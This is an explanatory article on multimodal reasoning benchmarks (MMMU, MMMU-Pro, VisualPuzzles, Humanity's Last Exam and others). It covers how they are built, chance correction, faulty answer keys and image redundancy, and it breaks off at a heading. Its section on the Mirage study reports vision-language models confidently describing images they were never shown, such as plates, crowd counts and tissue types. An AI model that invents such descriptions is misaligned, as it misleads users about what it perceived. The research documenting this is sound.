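# Benchmarks for multimodal reasoning: expert STEM tests, symbolic puzzles and everyday scenes

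## What is a multimodal reasoning benchmark, and what does a score on one mean?

A multimodal reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions that combine pictures with text and have known answers. Researchers put the questions to an AI system and report the percentage it gets right. "Multimodal" means that the input comes in more than one form, here images and words. "Reasoning" means that the system has to work out the answer from several pieces of information rather than read it directly off the picture. The current version of *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) counts 358 peer-reviewed multimodal benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 and lists 73 of them under reasoning.

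### Putting a question to a model

These benchmarks test vision-language models, which accept images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call them multimodal large language models. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An image encoder turns the picture into a long series of numbers, which the model joins to the numerical form of the words. A language model then writes a reply from the combined sequence, one word or word fragment at a time.

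*Mind with Eyes* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the methods in use by March 2025 and reported that nearly all of them build the chain of reasoning in language. In the simplest methods, the model encodes the image once, at the start, and then works only with text. Some models return to the image midway to crop or enlarge a region identified in their written reasoning. A model that encodes the image only once and misses a small detail has little chance of recovering it later, however much text it writes.

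In a typical multiple-choice item, the model receives one or more images, a question, a list of lettered options and an instruction on how to reply. In *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025), the instruction is to think step by step and end with a line containing the word "Answer" and one letter. A short program finds the letter and checks it against the key. The working before the answer is the model's test-time reasoning, and testers can lengthen, shorten or forbid it, which changes the score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 34.0% of the benchmark's puzzles right when it had to answer at once and 41.3% when it wrote out its working. The main results list the higher figure for each model.

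Free-form answers are harder to mark. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses rules that search a long reply for numbers and concluding phrases. If the search finds nothing, an open question is marked wrong, but a multiple-choice question is assigned a random option, so a garbled reply to one is still marked correct about a quarter of the time. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark answers. Of the 358 benchmarks in the survey, 87% use fixed rules for at least part of the grading, 38% use a language model as judge and under 6% use human raters.

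### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

Suppose a photograph shows a glass measuring jug on a kitchen scale. Water fills the jug to the 300 ml line, and the needle of the scale points to 700 g. How much does the empty jug weigh: 300 g, 400 g, 700 g or 1,000 g?

The solver needs perception to find the waterline and the needle and read both correctly, and knowledge that a millilitre of water weighs one gram. The solver also needs reasoning to see that the scale shows the jug and water together, and so to subtract 300 g from 700 g to get 400 g.

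A mistake in any of these produces a wrong answer, and it is rarely possible to tell from the answer where the mistake occurred. A model that misreads the waterline as 400 ml but reasons correctly will choose 300 g, and so will a model that reads everything correctly but gives the weight of the water instead of the jug. Yue and colleagues intended MMMU to measure all three abilities at once. When expert annotators traced 150 wrong answers by GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, to their causes, none of the three accounted for more than 35% of the errors.

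Researchers have two common ways of separating the abilities. A text-only baseline is the model's score when testers withhold the image. If the jug question had mentioned the 300 ml and the 700 g, a model could answer it without the photograph, so the question wouldn't test whether the model can read the image. Caption substitution replaces the image with a written description, such as "a jug with water up to the 300 ml line stands on a scale that shows 700 g". The model no longer has to interpret the image, so any remaining errors come from knowledge or reasoning. The method depends on the quality of the caption, since a description that leaves out the waterline makes the question unanswerable.

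### Three kinds of test

Small changes to the jug question can change which ability it mainly tests. If the jug is filled with ethanol, most people can no longer answer, because they do not know that a millilitre of ethanol weighs about 0.79 grams. The question then belongs in a STEM test, the usual short name for a benchmark of exam-style questions that include images and require specialist knowledge, mostly in science, mathematics, engineering and medicine. MMMU is the best known, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how multimodal testing has evolved, compares it to a qualifying exam. One computer-science question in MMMU shows a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine drawn as circles and arrows. GPT-4V identified that some of the circles were double but failed to interpret them as accepting states, the states in which the machine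 approves its input.

A symbolic puzzle asks about abstract shapes, grids or diagrams and is meant to be solvable without specialist knowledge. One item in VisualPuzzles shows a large triangle with seven squares inside it and asks how many more triangles than squares the picture contains. The answer is three. Finding it takes only careful counting, including the small triangles between the squares and the large one that encloses everything.

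An everyday-scene test consists mostly of photographs or video frames of ordinary situations, and common sense should be enough to answer it. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a series of frames in which a man shaves in front of a mirror and then turns his head to the left. The solver has to choose from five explanations for why he looks left. He might be checking his shave or responding to something in the room, but the later frames show him picking up a shirt from that side. To work out the answer, the solver has to connect the glance in one frame with the shirt in the next.

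### Design choices

Benchmarks differ in the type of image, the number of images per question, the knowledge a solver needs, the source of the questions, the answer format, how the makers filter questions, and the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions or a sample of them. In *MMR-Life*, Li and colleagues compare ten benchmarks on several of these features. Here are their entries for the three benchmarks above, with the answer format added.

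| Benchmark | Kind of image | Images per question | Knowledge needed | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | mixed | 1.05 | high | 94% multiple choice, 6% open |
| VisualPuzzles | symbolic | 1 | low | four options |
| MMR-Life | natural | 7.22 | low | five options |

The number of images affects what a score measures. With seven pictures, the model has to track the same person or object from one to the next, so the score reflects memory across images as well as inference.

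Models train on enormous amounts of web material. If that material included a benchmark question, or only its picture, the model may be recalling the answer instead of working it out. The usual remedy is to write new questions, as MMR-Life does, but this is only a partial fix when the pictures are old. In the survey, 89% of the benchmarks reuse existing images or video, and the survey notes that a new question about a memorised figure still doesn't test whether a model can interpret an unfamiliar image.

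Benchmark builders filter candidate questions, mostly by having people remove ambiguous or trivial ones. A growing minority of benchmarks also select by model failure, keeping a question only if some model got it wrong. MMR-Life drops only the questions that three small models all answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is stricter and admits only questions that the leading models got wrong. The survey finds some form of screening by models in 15% of benchmarks from 2024 and 20% of those from 2026. It notes that selecting by model failure lowers scores most for the filtering model and closely related models, because the questions they could answer have been removed. It also notes that the procedure raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because good models are marked wrong on them and they pass as hard questions.

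Benchmarks measure human performance differently, so "below human level" means something different on each test. For MMMU, 90 final-year college students answered questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks. The 70 volunteers who took VisualPuzzles had no outside help, and the paper reports their scores as percentiles. The MMR-Life baseline is the average score of 12 students who answered a 210-question sample without books or internet.

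### Validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reasoning benchmark may lack it if the score instead reflects visual perception, memorised facts or skill at spotting the odd option out. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, when one model outscores another, the gap should come from the ability being tested and not from some simpler cause. The jug question with ethanol would therefore be a poor measure of reasoning, since two models that reason equally well would get different marks if only one had the density of ethanol in its training data.

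Representativeness is how closely a benchmark's questions resemble the situations its score is meant to generalize to. A benchmark can have sound construct validity but little representativeness. Song and colleagues, for example, took care to separate reasoning from knowledge, but they concede that their puzzles may not reflect the full diversity of real-world scenarios.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on something else, such as reading a patient's scan correctly or guiding a robot through a flat. It does not follow from the other two. Puzzles unlike anything in daily life could forecast useful skills quite well, while questions about photographs of kitchens could fail to forecast how well a model handles tasks in a real one. The only way to find out is to compare test scores with performance on the other task. Yue and colleagues warn that a score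 on MMMU does not map directly to a given rank among skilled adults, and they regard a high score as necessary for expert-level AI but not sufficient.

### Correcting for chance

A model that picks letters at random still scores something. This is the chance level: 25% with four options, 20% with five. Suppose a model can truly solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and call the chance level *c*. Its score *s* is then

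*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

and solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score:

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 58.69% on MMR-Life, which has five options per question. Correcting for guessing gives (0.5869 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 48%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 57.0% on VisualPuzzles, which has four options, so its corrected score is (0.570 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 43%. The raw scores differ by less than two points, but the corrected scores differ by nearly six. The effect grows as the difference in the number of options grows. A raw score of 50% corrects to 0% on a yes-or-no test, 33% with four options and 44% with ten. MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU, adopted ten options to make guessing less likely to succeed.

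The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all the options, but real models often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out one of four options, and then guesses among the other three, scores about 33%. The formula converts this to 11% of questions solved, though the model has solved none. Uneven answer keys can also raise scores. On MMMU's validation questions, random choice scores 22.1%, but always picking the most frequent answer letter in each subject scores 26.8%. Some models score below chance. The weakest of the 37 models on MMR-Life scored 14.13%, which corrects to about −7%. A negative value cannot be a share of solved questions, and it may mean that the wrong options attracted the model or that the grader could not find its answers.

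Correcting scores for guessing, even perfectly, does not account for how hard the questions are. The 48% and the 43% come from different models as well as different tests, so they cannot show whether everyday scenes are easier than puzzles. Comparing scores from the same model helps, but only partly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 90.5% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and 55.8% on its successor, ChartQAPro. The first score is close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. ChartQAPro changed the charts' sources and layout and the type of reasoning, and added questions with no valid answer. The prompts behind the two published scores may also have differed. According to the survey, nobody can tell from the 35-point drop whether the model had trouble reading the new charts or trouble declining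 to answer.

The problem is much smaller within a single benchmark. The correction adjusts every model's score by the same rule, so the ranking stays the same, and raw percentages are enough to show which of two models did better on the same questions under the same instructions. Small gaps still need care, because a score near 57% on a test of 1,168 questions, the size of VisualPuzzles, has a sampling margin of almost three points either way.

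## How are expert STEM tests built, and how do models score on them?

Most expert STEM tests take their questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks. Builders look for questions that include a picture and have one agreed answer. MMMU set this pattern in 2023, when the best vision-language models answered a little over half of its questions correctly. By September 2026, the best models were getting about 90% on questions from its successor.

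### Where MMMU's questions come from

Yue and colleagues started from common university majors and kept those in which students regularly work with images. They left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects came with a useful picture. This left 30 subjects in six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. About half of the test questions are in science and engineering.

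About 50 university students, including some of the paper's authors, then collected questions in the fields they were studying. They searched textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new questions where necessary. To make it less likely that models had memorised the answers, they looked for questions whose answers were in a separate place, such as at the back of the textbook. A model that trained on the whole textbook may still have memorised them.

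The students collected about 13,000 questions. The authors removed duplicates, corrected formatting and typing errors, and discarded roughly a tenth of the questions as too easy. Of the 11,550 that remained, 10,500 form the test set and 900 a validation set that developers can use to tune their systems. The other 150 are examples that testers can show a model before the test. About 18% of the questions come with a written explanation of the answer.

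Yue, Ni and colleagues sort MMMU's images into 30 types on the benchmark's project page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*. One image can belong to several types. Diagrams (3,184) and tables (2,267) are by far the most common. There are 770 photographs, 573 chemical structures and 335 pieces of sheet music, but only 20 DNA sequences.

### Why test expertise?

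Yue and colleagues built MMMU to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which other researchers had defined as an AI system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. Because the definition compares AI with skilled adults, they argued that the natural place to start is the exams that colleges use to assess them. Text-only benchmarks of this kind already existed, but benchmarks with images mostly tested everyday knowledge. The closest to what they wanted was ScienceQA, which consists mainly of elementary and middle-school questions, and the model CogVLM had already scored 92% on its image questions.

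Exam questions have practical advantages too. Specialists have agreed on the answers, so a program can mark thousands of responses without a human judge. Many questions also resemble parts of professional work. MMMU includes 198 MRI scans, CT scans and X-rays and 162 technical blueprints, and a model that can't read these is unlikely to be much help to a radiologist or an engineer. Even a model that can read them may be of limited help, because a radiologist has to decide which scan to order and compare it with the patient's earlier ones, and a question with one picture and four options tests neither skill.

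### First scores

GPT-4V got 55.7% of the test questions right, against 23.9% for random choice. The best open models in the original comparison, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, scored about 34%. GPT-4V did best in humanities and social science (76.3%) and worst in technology and engineering (41.7%). The authors attribute this gap to arts and humanities images looking more like ordinary pictures and the questions needing less reasoning.

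GPT-4V scored 76.1% on the easy questions, about 35 points ahead of the best open model in the comparison. On the hard questions it scored 31.2%, and its lead shrank to less than two points. Most of the models compared scored close to chance on these questions, so in 2023 the hard questions barely separated strong models from weak ones.

The leaderboard has included the scores of student volunteers since January 2024. In each subject, three students answered the same 30 validation questions. Across all subjects, the weakest results came to 76.2%, the middle ones to 82.6% and the best to 88.6%, while GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same questions. Nobody scored 88.6% on the whole set, because each student answered questions only in their own subject. A model that reaches this level has matched 30 good students, each working in their own field, which no single person could be expected to do, though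 the students were not yet professionals.

### Why GPT-4V got questions wrong

Annotators examined 150 GPT-4V errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. The rest came from misread text, refusals to answer, faulty answer keys and failures to extract the answer from a long reply.

Some perception errors were very basic, such as getting pictures in the wrong order when the question said to read them from left to right and top to bottom. GPT-4V also tended to rely on text more than images. For a cartoon that showed the United States as a "savior", it used its general idea of imperialism instead of what the artist had drawn. In reasoning errors, GPT-4V read the image correctly and recalled the relevant facts but still went wrong, for example by skipping a step in a calculation.

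With 150 errors, a share of 35% has a sampling margin of nearly eight points either way, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. The shares also depend on how the annotators classified errors. If GPT-4V misread part of an image because it lacked specialist knowledge, they counted the error as missing knowledge. Under a different rule, some of these would have been perception errors.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis in *MMGist* for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger Google model. They attributed 41.5% of its errors to reasoning, 22.8% to perception and 17.9% to missing knowledge, with the rest split between misunderstood questions and miscalculations. A different mix of questions, rather than better perception, could explain part of the difference between the two analyses. MMGist combines questions from 18 benchmarks, including visual logic puzzles, and leaves out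 those that most models already answer correctly.

### The problem of missing knowledge

Expert tests share the weakness of the ethanol jug question, since a model that reasons well can still fail because it lacks one fact. A sample question on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), an independent tester's page for MMMU's successor, asks what best explains a trend shown in an image. The options are migration to Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, and famine after crop failures. A model could read the trend perfectly and still have to guess if it lacked the historical knowledge. But a model trained on a lot of text about the Silk Road might recognise the standard explanation and choose it with hardly any reasoning.

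Yuan and colleagues found signs that scores on expert tests depend heavily on knowledge. On questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, commercial models averaged 55.2% and large open models 38.7%, a gap of 16.5 points. On questions about diagrams and reading text in images, the gap was less than four points. The open models evidently interpreted images almost as well as the commercial ones, but fell behind when they had to combine image content with specialist knowledge. These open models had 10 to 38 billion parameters, and smaller models generally store fewer facts.

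Another experiment helps to separate knowledge from reasoning. The researchers ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does at test time. More reasoning can correct a mistake in a derivation, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Between low and high effort, the average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% on mathematics and science questions and from 53.9% to 60.1% on the MMMU questions, but only from 42.5% to 43.7% on medical questions. This suggests that reasoning limits scores much more in mathematics than in medicine, where models either know what a scan shows or don't. The gain on the MMMU questions was in between, so some of the mistakes there were reasoning errors that a longer attempt could fix.

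### Scores in 2026

Vals AI tested 93 model versions on about 1,700 MMMU-Pro questions in a four-option version. The results show how quickly the scores rose.

| Model | Version or release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 64.0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 90.6% |

The top score in the table rose by more than 23 points in the 15 months to November 2025, but by only three more by September 2026. The fifteen best models scored between 87.5% and 90.6%. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so most differences between neighbouring models could be noise. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and does not run it on new models.

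Vals AI points out that the leading models have slightly passed the best human result of 88.6%. The comparison is rough, because the students answered questions from the original MMMU and the models answered questions from MMMU-Pro. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation questions and between 62% and 64% in Vals AI's runs, so the newer questions seem to be harder, if anything, and the comparison probably doesn't favor the models.

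Saturation is common beyond MMMU. Yuan and colleagues gave 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks to 12 models, ranging from small and cheap to the most advanced. On 49.7% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. The researchers removed these questions, faulty questions, and those that models could answer without the image, which left 15.7% of MMMU. The average score on the expert-knowledge questions fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, but the ranking of 27 models across all 18 benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

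Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months. Test makers have responded by narrowing the subject, using less familiar images, filtering questions more strictly or changing how they count a success.

### Other designs

MathVista, which appeared shortly before MMMU, covers only mathematical questions about images. This makes a wrong answer a little easier to interpret, since gaps in a model's knowledge of medicine or history don't matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* describes a 1,000-question version that mixes multiple-choice and free-response questions. The lab has collected about 253,000 answers to these questions and does not consider the set saturated.

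EMMA, from 2025, covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. Its questions were chosen so that the text alone is not enough to answer them, and a model has to reason about the image. EMMA therefore avoids the questions in older sets that models can answer without looking at the image, but it still requires specialist knowledge.

MMMU's images come largely from teaching materials, whose diagrams are drawn to be clear. Working scientists often deal with messier images. For *Scientists' First Exam*, the PrismaX Team (2025) asked experts in astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science to suggest tasks from their own research. They then turned raw data, such as spectra, protein structures and weather records, into images. The benchmark has 830 questions across 66 tasks, with an average of 2.3 images per question and a maximum of 18. OpenAI's o3 scored highest,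 with 34.08% on the English version. It scored 63% in materials science and 24% in astronomy, where many tasks involve estimating numbers from noisy spectra.

The exam has three levels: perceiving a signal, understanding what it means, and comparing several images. GPT-4.1 scored 26.6% at the comparison level and o3 scored 36.5%, but both scored about 30% at the understanding level, which depends most on specialist knowledge. The team takes this as a sign that newer models have improved more in reasoning than in knowledge. That is plausible, but the comparison level has only 125 questions.

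Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, scored only 8.04%, the lowest of all 16 models, because the testers limited every reply to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). The model used up this allowance on reasoning before it could finish its answers. It scored 81.34% on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro run, where reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens. The two tests differ in difficulty, but the 8.04% score is almost useless as a measure of Gemini's scientific ability.

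### The image questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to build a test that would stay hard. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the exam's questions, with a $500,000 prize pool for the best ones. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the leading models failed, and these went on to human reviewers. The public set contains 2,500 questions.

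Only about 14% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, or roughly 350, require understanding an image. The overall score therefore mostly measures text reasoning and knowledge, and two models with the same total could differ widely on the image questions. Most questions ask for an exact answer, and the multiple-choice ones have at least five options, so guessing helps less than on MMMU.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% overall and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. The authors acknowledge that this filtering partly explains the low early scores. Stanford HAI reports that leading models then gained 30 percentage points in one year.

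### VIALS-AA: scientific images with tools

*VIALS-AA* (2026) lets models run code and use tools to inspect scientific images, whereas in the tests so far they only look at an image and answer. Models can zoom in, adjust the contrast or measure something, as a scientist would. The benchmark has 161 tasks and is a version of Handshake AI's VIALS by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Each model attempts every task three times, and a task counts as solved only if all three answers are right. At launch on November 6, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, or 103 tasks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

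The all-three rule makes these scores lower than they would be on an ordinary test. GPT-6 Astra solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so its accuracy on a single attempt must be between 63% and about 75%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also solved about three-quarters at least once but scored only 45%. Testing each question once would have hidden much of this difference in reliability. Artificial Analysis argues that scientists can't rely on a result that changes from one run to the next.

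One task shows a gel, a slab on which proteins separate by weight, and asks for the weight range of the protein spot labelled 22. The solver has to know how such a gel works and read the spot's height against a scale. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right answer, 40–50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the marks on the scale, calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons and gave the same answer. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines over it, and answered 50–70. It seems to have measured the position of the label "22" instead of the faint spot the label pointed to.

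The record of each step shows that Grok's mistake was one of perception, which a single-letter answer on MMMU would not have revealed. The final score still combines perception, knowledge and reasoning, and with 161 tasks it has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key begin to matter once models get most questions right. In an analysis of 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, three (2%) came from faulty annotation. GPT-4V got about 44% of the questions wrong, so faulty annotation caused errors on roughly 0.9% of all questions. That is negligible for a model that scores 56%, but the same faulty questions could account for about a tenth of the remaining errors of a model that scores 90%. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases.

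Selecting questions by model failure raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. If the builders keep only the questions that models are marked wrong on, 19 of the 95 sound questions remain, along with all 5 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used experts and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published studies. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the questions appeared to have incorrect or misleading answers. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

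In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some corrections affected only the written explanation, which graders ignore, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. One wrong answer concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another decides whether to accept it. If the same model does both jobs, it should in theory accept everything, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because the question's author mistook small rounding differences in computer chips for a property of the method.

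The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Scores rose by seven to ten points on average. On the questions whose wording or answer they had corrected, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The ranking of the seven models in their results did not change. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models tested. They used answers from AI models as one source of evidence when checking the questions, which could have tilted some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

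Multiple-choice image tests have similar faults. Yuan and colleagues found that 27.8% of the 695 questions that all 12 of their models got wrong were defective. Some had a wrong key, and others were ambiguous or had a marking rule that rejected correct answers. A wrong key is harder to spot when only a few models are available. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, a 1,500-question set that covers science and mathematics as well as perception. On 134 questions, every readable answer from the three models tested was the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers call these candidates for human review, not confirmed errors. Agreement alone can't prove that the key is wrong, because models often make the same mistake. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option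 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

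## How much of a STEM score depends on the image?

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without seeing it. One MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, represented by a figure in the drawing. The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Anyone who knows that the Grange was a farmers' movement in the nineteenth-century United States can answer without looking at the cartoon. Another question shows a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the names of the five stages. Only one option lists the stages in the right order, so a solver who remembers the order does not need the diagram.

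In both cases the text makes the image redundant. This depends on the solver as well as the question, because a student who had never heard of the Grange would have to search the cartoon for clues. Researchers had noticed the problem by 2017. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), a commentary, reports that in that year the makers of VQA v2, a popular set of questions about images, tested a model that ignored the images. It got 67% of the yes-or-no questions right and 27% of the open-ended ones.

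### How MMMU-Pro tried to close the shortcuts

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rebuilt MMMU as *MMMU-Pro* in three steps. They first gave the questions, without images, to four text-only models. Each model attempted every question ten times and had to give an answer even if it responded that it needed the image. The team dropped a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times. This rule is lenient, since a question could stay in even if two models answered it correctly every time. The team then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each subject.

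The next step raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or a photo. In this version the model receives no typed text and has to read the question from the image.

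| Model | MMMU (validation) | After the filter, 4 options | 10 options | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two columns, which gives GPT-4o 51.9%. The models in the study scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

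Only the filter directly targeted redundant images, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by just 4.4 points. The extra options lowered it by 10.7. About half of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. Corrected for chance, a score of 64.7% with four options means that GPT-4o could solve about 53% of the questions. If it had guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 59% with ten options, but it scored 54.0%. The remaining five points probably reflect the content of the new options. Yue, Zheng and colleagues noticed that models often pick the closest option instead of working out a definite answer, and a longer list offers more options that are nearly right. Both effects make the test harder without making the image more necessary.

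The screenshots make it impossible to test a model on the text alone, because the question is part of the image. But the diagram inside the screenshot can still be redundant. A model that can read a question like the one about the Grange can still answer it from the words. The screenshots mainly test whether a model can read a question and interpret a figure within one picture, and some open models were much worse at this than others. LLaVA-OneVision-72B could transcribe the text almost as accurately as GPT-4o, but it lost 14 points, while GPT-4o lost about four. VILA-1.5-40B fell almost to the chance level.

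The best models' scores have since recovered. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon led with 89% in late November 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon had 88%. Yue, Zheng and colleagues estimated that the best students would score 85.4% on the ten-option version, though no student took it. They assumed that students who had written out a solution to an MMMU question would still get it right with ten options, and replaced their other answers with random choices.

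### What models do when the image is missing

The MMMU-Pro paper conceded that subtle shortcuts might remain. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) looked for them by removing the images without telling the model. The Stanford researchers first wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. The mirage rate is the share of replies, as judged by GPT-5, that described the missing image without expressing doubt or admitting that the model saw none.

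On average, every recent model the researchers tested described images it had not been given more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added an instruction common in benchmark tests, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

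Training can make models less likely to answer when the image is blank or does not match the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that teaches ten base models to recognise such cases. The share of these questions that the models answered anyway fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the trained models sometimes declined to answer when the image was fine.

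The mirage rate doesn't measure how often a model's bluffs are correct. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, the last two of which ask about videos. The other three were medical or biological, and covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and clinical exam questions (MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts were the same in both conditions, including their references to an image.

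They then calculated a mirage score for each model on each benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the two accuracies, is about 0.63. Across the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. Asadi and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer most of the questions in these benchmarks.

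### Reading the mirage score

The paper gives exact counts for three models on three of the benchmarks. The percentages and ratios below follow from them.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 |
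| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount that images added, which is the same as a mirage score above 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro falls just short of 0.5 on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, based on counts from a later experiment in the paper. The runs in that experiment may have differed from those behind the general claim.

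A larger problem is that the mirage score includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed at random without the images would get about half of them right. If it scored 70% with the images, its mirage score would be 0.71, even though it had used no information from the text. This probably explains part of the paper's finding that medical benchmarks are the most susceptible. On MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which have five options, the three models in the table have an average mirage score of 0.63, about the same as on MMMU-Pro.

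Correcting both accuracies for chance lowers the mirage score. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's score falls from 0.63 to 0.45 if it was given four options per question, or to 0.56 if it was given ten. So the text alone could account for roughly half of GPT-5.1's correct answers beyond those expected from chance. That is still a large share, given that MMMU-Pro's makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

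*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues that models will need the image for fewer questions as they learn more facts. As evidence it cites the rise in the mirage rate from 43% for GPT-4.1 to 93.5% for GPT-5.1. But this rate counts confident descriptions of missing images whether or not they lead to the right answer, so the rise could mean only that GPT-5.1 less often responds that the image is missing. The accuracy of Google's models is evidence against the paper's claim, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all three benchmarks with images and lower on all three without them.

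### Telling the model to guess

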